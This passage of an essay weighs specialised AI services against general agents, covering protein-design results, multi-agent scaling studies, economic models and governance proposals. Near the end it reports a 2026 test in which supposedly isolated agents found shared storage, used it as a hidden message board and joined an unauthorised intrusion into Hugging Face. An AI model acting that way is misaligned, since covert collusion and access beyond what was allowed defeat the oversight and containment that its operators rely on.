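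According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), RFdiffusion's developers had reported a success rate of 19%. They used five targets, as OpenAI did, and the two sets overlapped. OpenAI acknowledged that its own rate of 10.9% was lower, and pointed out that such rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers screen the candidates and what they count as attachment. The two figures are therefore only roughly comparable. OpenAI's rate also came from general and specialised models working together, and GPT-6.2 might have done worse alone.

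In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 did write the sequences itself, for proteins whose structures were already known. For two of the targets, 85% and 62% of its designs attached. It also redesigned parts of antibodies. In one set, 128 of 182 variants still worked, and in another, 179 of 272 did. These rates are much higher partly because the model started from proteins that already did the job. However, half of the amino acids in a typical design for one target differed from the original, so the model wasn't merely copying.

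Results on computer tests are mixed. In MotifBench, a model must design a new protein around a given fragment. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, but a newer internal OpenAI model succeeded on 43.7% of designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. On PoseBusters, a test of predicting how a small molecule fits into a protein, GPT-6.2 scored 93% and the specialised model DiffDock-L scored 50%. OpenAI cautioned that some of its models may have scored higher because they had memorised publicly available structures.

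Breadth explains more of a general model's performance in protein design than in programming or mathematics. GPT-6.2 could combine its knowledge of biology with writing and running programs to explore possible shapes. Scientists could also tell it in ordinary language how many coils a protein should have or which amino acid it should bury on contact, a kind of control that RFdiffusion lacks. Breadth doesn't explain why the internal model did better than GPT-6.2 on MotifBench, because both models are broad.

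凤凰网 pointed out that a general model handling the whole design process would let a company buy one subscription instead of maintaining a set of specialised tools. That would be a large saving for a laboratory that needs a new kind of design every month. For now, a laboratory that wants to repeat OpenAI's first experiment needs the specialised tools as well as a general model.

### Where narrow systems still lead

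The reverse problem, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, still belongs to narrow systems. Faisal reports an average TM-score of 0.38 for OpenAI's best internal model and 0.93 for ESMFold2. The TM-score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. After a computer has laid the two shapes over each other as well as it can, the score for a protein with *L* amino acids is

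TM-score = (1/*L*) Σ 1 / (1 + (*d*ᵢ/*d*₀)²)

where *d*ᵢ is the distance between the predicted and real positions of amino acid *i*, and *d*₀ is a reference distance that depends on the protein's length. An amino acid in exactly the right place contributes 1 to the sum, and one that is off by *d*₀ contributes a half. Biologists usually take a score above 0.5 to mean that two proteins have the same overall fold, while unrelated proteins score around 0.2. An average of 0.38 is therefore better than chance but too low for most practical uses.

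Structure prediction suits a narrow system unusually well. The input and output always have the same form, researchers can score the answers exactly, and biologists have published more than 200,000 measured structures for a model to train on. These conditions are close to Garfinkel's imaginary world with a trillion Shakespearean sonnets. A general model also has less need to master the task if it can use ESMFold2 as a tool. Narrow systems may therefore last longest as services that general models call, which is still compatible with CAIS.

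Some researchers think specialised models could take over much more of the work. In March 2026, Belova, Kansal and colleagues proposed in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that "societies" of small language models, each an expert in one field, replace large general models. A small general model would coordinate them. If someone asked it to evaluate a new medicine, it would send parts of the question to a biochemistry model and a legal model and combine their answers.

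The proposal depends on how the experts are trained. Belova and colleagues acknowledge that a small model trained on good textbooks and papers may recall a field well but reason about it poorly. They would therefore add exercises generated from explicit structures such as knowledge graphs, which record facts as links between things. If a graph links one drug to an enzyme and that enzyme to a second drug, a program can turn the links into a question about whether the drugs interact. The links also supply the reasoning for the answer, so the exercise doesn't depend on another language model getting the facts right.

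Their economic argument is that AI's main use of energy has shifted from training models to running them, and that reasoning models have multiplied the computation each question needs. In the invented cost example, a general model that customers used directly could never recover its training cost once each task had 95 million uses. If long reasoning raised the general model's cost per use tenfold, from 3 cents to 30, that limit would fall to about 6.6 million. The comparison assumes that the narrow system does equally good work without the long reasoning, which Belova and colleagues need to show.

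The measurements concern particular tasks. In some studies, models trained on carefully chosen, textbook-quality material outperformed models trained on much more text of lower quality. In controlled tests, networks made of separate modules learned from far fewer examples when the modules matched the structure of the task. But this second result depends on already knowing the right way to divide the task, and Ngo objected that for many tasks nobody knows how.

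Their larger claims are forecasts that a society of small models will use orders of magnitude less energy per question, run on phones, and eventually approach the breadth of AGI. Using only a few small models for each question should save energy. It is much less certain that the answers would match those of a large general model, because the experts must reason well and the small orchestrator must select the right ones for each question.

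Belova and colleagues also argue that large models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, which already have rigorous formal structures. OpenAI's protein results, eight months later, weaken this claim, although GPT-6.2 did much of its design work by writing code, and OpenAI's best model remained weak at structure prediction. Belova and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry 2 as a successful specialised system, but by 2025 a general model had scored higher at the IMO than AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof combined.

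Even if small models win most of the market, large general models may still be used to produce them. Belova and colleagues warn that indiscriminately using one language model to write another's training data can make quality stall or collapse, and they would build their experts from curated sources instead. In 2023, Drexler suggested starting from a general model and adapting it. If his approach is cheaper for the same quality, growing demand for small specialised models will increase the incentive to train large general ones.

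## One agent or many, 2023 to 2026

In his revised account, Drexler expects developers to adapt general models to particular jobs and then combine them. In recent essays he has argued that this is already normal practice, and that systems with many components and some form of orchestration now dominate AI. The claim is easy to support if almost anything counts as a component. By that standard, a coding assistant that searches files, runs tests and uses a second copy of itself to review the result has several components. How closely such a system resembles CAIS depends on how much its components differ and on what goals people give it.

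### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of general intelligence but have complementary skills and pass work to one another. Their hypothesis is close to Drexler's, and they cite his 2019 report as a precedent. In their example, an orchestrator produces a financial report by assigning one agent to search for news and company filings, another to extract the revenue and income figures, and a third to write code that analyses the trends. It then combines the results into a report that no agent in the group could have produced alone.

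Tomašev and colleagues argue that frontier models (the most capable available) cost too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough. The resulting demand supports many specialised agents, and developers focus on routing work among them. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, they think specialised ones might still cost slightly less. Standard communication protocols make it easier to combine agents from different developers.

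Falling prices weaken this argument for any fixed job. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing cost of a given AI workload falls fourfold or more each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $1 in five years, and few customers would set up a specialised agent to save part of a dollar. The argument still works for jobs that people run in enormous numbers. It may also work for the newest models, which could need much more computation than their predecessors.

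The agents in the financial example differ mainly in their tools. One general model with a search engine, a document reader and permission to run code could write the whole report. A company might still separate the jobs for security, perhaps to keep the agent that reads the internet away from confidential accounts.

Drexler saw a collection of services as the safer path. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a patchwork of existing agents could become generally intelligent without anybody planning it or noticing, for instance when someone adds a better orchestrator.

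### Different services and copies of one model

A system with several agents may contain only one model. In Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, described in the 2025 paper *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a single language model plays five doctors on a panel. One keeps a ranked list of possible illnesses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks the others' work. Microsoft researchers tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which it had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis.

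With OpenAI's o3 playing all five doctors, MAI-DxO was right in about 80% of cases, compared with about 79% for o3 alone. The panel's tests cost about 70% less, and a more thorough version of MAI-DxO was right in 85.5% of cases. MAI-DxO is a service in Drexler's sense, with a bounded task, but it is poor evidence that the economy needs many different models, because its medical knowledge came from a general model.

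Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offered a mathematical argument for specialists that really do differ. Suppose there are *K* tasks and *N* training examples. A single model has to learn from inputs that vary in *D* dimensions, while each specialist's inputs vary in at most *d*, a much smaller number. Leaving out constants, the errors are roughly

single model = *N*^(−1/*D*)

specialists = *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*)

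With 10 tasks, *D* = 20 and *d* = 5, the specialists do better once there are more than about 4.6 million examples. At 10 billion examples, their error is about a third of the single model's.

The result depends on assumptions that favor the specialists. It assumes that somebody has already divided the tasks correctly, that the router assigning them makes almost no mistakes, and that the single model must learn the whole 20-dimensional space without discovering the simpler structure inside it. The formula also leaves out transfer, so learning one task never helps with another. The success of general models in mathematics and programming suggests that large networks find much of the simpler structure themselves.

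Services with different owners have further problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures among agents that work for different people and keep their information private. A suitable agent may go undiscovered, or the wording of a request may determine which agent gets the job. An earlier list of failures in teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace has no equivalent of either. Drexler's map of tasks and services addresses the problem of matching tasks to agents, but a company that runs copies of one model under one orchestrator mostly avoids it.

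### When a team beats a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of agents with single agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 configurations. The six benchmarks included web research, financial analysis, software repair and planning in a game. Every configuration had the same prompts, tools and computing budget, so a team couldn't win simply by using more computation. In some teams the agents worked independently and pooled their answers. In others they talked to each other directly, reported to an orchestrator, or did both.

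In financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, in relative terms. In web research, agents that talked to each other directly scored 9.2% higher. In game planning, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can do at the same time, but each step of a plan depends on the steps before it. A team also has to compress what each member knows into messages, and with a fixed computation budget, each member has less for its own work. These measurements support Ngo's objection about writing an essay.

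Independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams whose orchestrator checked the work before combining it. The difference supports Drexler's view that separate systems can usefully check one another, though the checker can be another copy of the same model.

Teams also tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. That threshold is rough, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, though the model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues held back for testing. If the pattern persists, people will have less reason to use teams as general models improve, although they will also give better models harder work.

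Mert Cemri and colleagues studied why teams of agents fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they collected more than 1,600 records of teams at work in seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks down the failures in a set of more than 200 records. About 42% came from the specification, such as unclear instructions or roles, 37% from poor coordination between agents and 21% from inadequate checking. Cemri's team concluded that better models alone would not prevent all of these failures, just as a badly organised company can fail with excellent staff.

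Newer models may be solving more of it than that conclusion suggests. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected people to need to design organisations of agents carefully, much as they design companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), he wrote that he had been wrong and that AI systems can learn to organise the work themselves. That helps collections of agents compete, but it also supports Ngo's view that systems will find their own divisions of labour.

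The philosopher Toby Ord examined how much extra agents contribute. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, describes his main result. If one agent needs *T* tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to reach a certain level of performance, then *n* agents need about

tokens per agent = *T* / *n*^λ

tokens in total = *T* × *n*^(1 − λ)

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) reports Ord's estimate that λ is between 0.48 and 0.68. At 0.5, four agents each use half as many tokens as a single agent would, and twice as many in total, so they could finish in half the time at double the cost. A hundred agents could finish in a tenth of the time at ten times the cost. Customers in a hurry will pay for this, but they are buying more copies, which don't need to have different skills.

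Larger experiments show similar diminishing returns. *Agensh* (2026) gave teams of agents six hours to recreate existing software. On the document converter pandoc, one agent passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.9% and 1,024 agents passed 55.1%, so the last eightfold increase added about four percentage points. The experiment limited time but not total computation, so it shows what a customer can gain by spending more, not whether a team uses the same budget better than one agent. For a set of web-development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, coordination used more tokens than the extra agents saved.

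Adding agents also helps little when they all lack the same necessary idea. *Danus* (2026) describes a system in which many agents explore different approaches to a mathematical proof. The system worked when the agents only had to find an existing route to the proof, but when the proof needed an idea the model could not propose, they repeated themselves without making progress until a person supplied it.

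*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports the most famous success of a large team of agents. OpenAI used about 10,000 of them to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. People chose which version of the problem each group of agents worked on and carried insights between groups. Nobody tried a single agent, so it is unknown how much teamwork contributed. Imas and colleagues cite an interview in which the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown credited coordination with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs and gave most of the credit to agents that can work alone for a long time.

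### Why better coordination could favour very large firms

Imas and colleagues built an economic model in which a group's success depends on both its members' skills and how well they coordinate. In their simplest example, a firm has to write code and documentation. Its competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding skill *c* and average writing skill *w*:

competence = 2 / (1/*c* + 1/*w*)

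Competence here is the harmonic mean of two skills, so one weak skill lowers it sharply. A coder with skills (9, 1) has a competence of only 1.8, and so does a writer with skills (1, 9). Together they average (5, 5), which gives a competence of 5. An AI with skills (4, 4) has a competence of 4, which is higher than either person's alone but lower than the pair's. Ten copies of the AI still average (4, 4) because they all have the same skills.

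The model allows only one kind of AI. If developers also sold an AI coder with skills (9, 1) and an AI writer with skills (1, 9), the two could form the same team as the humans, and Drexler's services would be worth combining. That advantage would disappear once a general model scored above 5 on both skills, and general models have been improving on many skills at once.

Coordination determines how large a firm should be. In the example, the output per worker of a firm with *m* workers is

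output per worker = competence × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*a* − 1)

where *a* measures how well the workers coordinate. The middle factor is the gain from dividing the work, which levels off as the firm grows. When *a* is below 1, the last factor is the cost of keeping everyone informed, and output per worker peaks at a size of 1.75/(1 − *a*) − 1. The human coders and writers have *a* = 0.75, so they do best in firms of six and produce 13.8 units each. For an AI with skills (4, 4), the formula gives the following results.

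| AI coordination (*a*) | Best number of copies | Output per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 11.0 |
| 0.85 | 11 | 13.7 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 18.3 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 21.6 |
| Above 1 | No limit | Keeps rising with size |

The AI catches up with the human team at about 0.85, even if it gets no better at coding or writing. Above 1, a larger firm always produces more per copy than a smaller one, so in a large enough market a single giant AI firm would supply nearly everything. Imas and colleagues suggest that AI might exceed 1 because copies of a model can exchange all their working information without summarising it and can share one objective, whereas people have limited attention and careers of their own.

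Current systems are far from that point. Ord's estimates of 0.48 to 0.68 are lower than any value in the table, though Imas and colleagues note that these estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner. The formula is an illustration, which they call a little "ad hoc". They expect regulation and competition between AI suppliers to hold back a giant firm in practice.

Such a firm could still pursue one open-ended goal, however many AI systems it contained. Giving each agent a bounded task doesn't guarantee that the group will stay within bounds either. Imas and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared storage area and turned it into a message board. The agents exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 agents took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. However, they were all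 taking the same kind of test, so they had little of the variety that Drexler expects to hinder collusion.

### The demand for autonomy

Economic pressure towards agents comes largely from the work they could do without people. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compared two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can replace them, and firms can create more agents by buying more computing power. The two production formulas are

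Tool World output = *K*^α × (*A* × *H*)^(1 − α)

Agent World output = *K*^α × (*A* × (*H* + ω*N*))^(1 − α)

where *K* is capital, *A* is the level of technology, *H* is the number of human workers and *N* is the number of AI agents. One agent does the work of ω people, a number that Sytsma varied between 1 and 10. The share α determines how much output depends on capital. AI speeds up research in both worlds, but only in Agent World can it also work as an independent researcher.

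Across many simulations, Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 its economy was, on average, three to four times as large. A few extreme simulations raise these averages, and in about 2% of cases Tool World grew faster. Much of the gap follows from the set-up, because a shortage of people limits Tool World by definition, while Agent World has no accidents, political resistance or transition costs. Sytsma calculated that restricting AI to tools would be worthwhile if it brought safety or other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's economic output, depending on people's attitude to risk.

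Drexler's model doesn't fit neatly into either world. A company that replaces its accountants with an automated accounting service has added to *N*, even though the service only does accounts and stops when they are finished. The estimates indicate a large reward for AI that works without people, but they don't separate bounded tasks from open-ended goals, and most human jobs consist largely of bounded tasks.

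AI models' ability to work alone has grown quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. METR reported in November 2026 that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Late in 2025, Tomašev and colleagues still listed horizons below three hours among the weaknesses of individual agents.

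Longer time horizons reduce the need to divide a project among several agents. But METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. Such tasks are bounded, so they are compatible with CAIS however long they take. Running a company for years also requires judgement about which tasks to take on, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues that people should choose tools even though the incentives favour agents. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he wrote that the main danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposed limits on computing power and strict legal liability to keep companies from building them, while allowing powerful systems that lack at least one of the three. Unlike Drexler, who saw weak incentives for unified agents, Aguirre expects companies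 to build them unless governments intervene.

His proposal might cost less than the gap between RAND's two worlds suggests, because it allows autonomous systems that do one job, and RAND's Tool World has none. It would be harder to apply to a patchwork, where every agent might lack one of the three properties while the group had them all. Its limits also depend on a system's abilities, so a narrow trading system told to make as much money as possible could escape the strictest ones despite having an open-ended goal.
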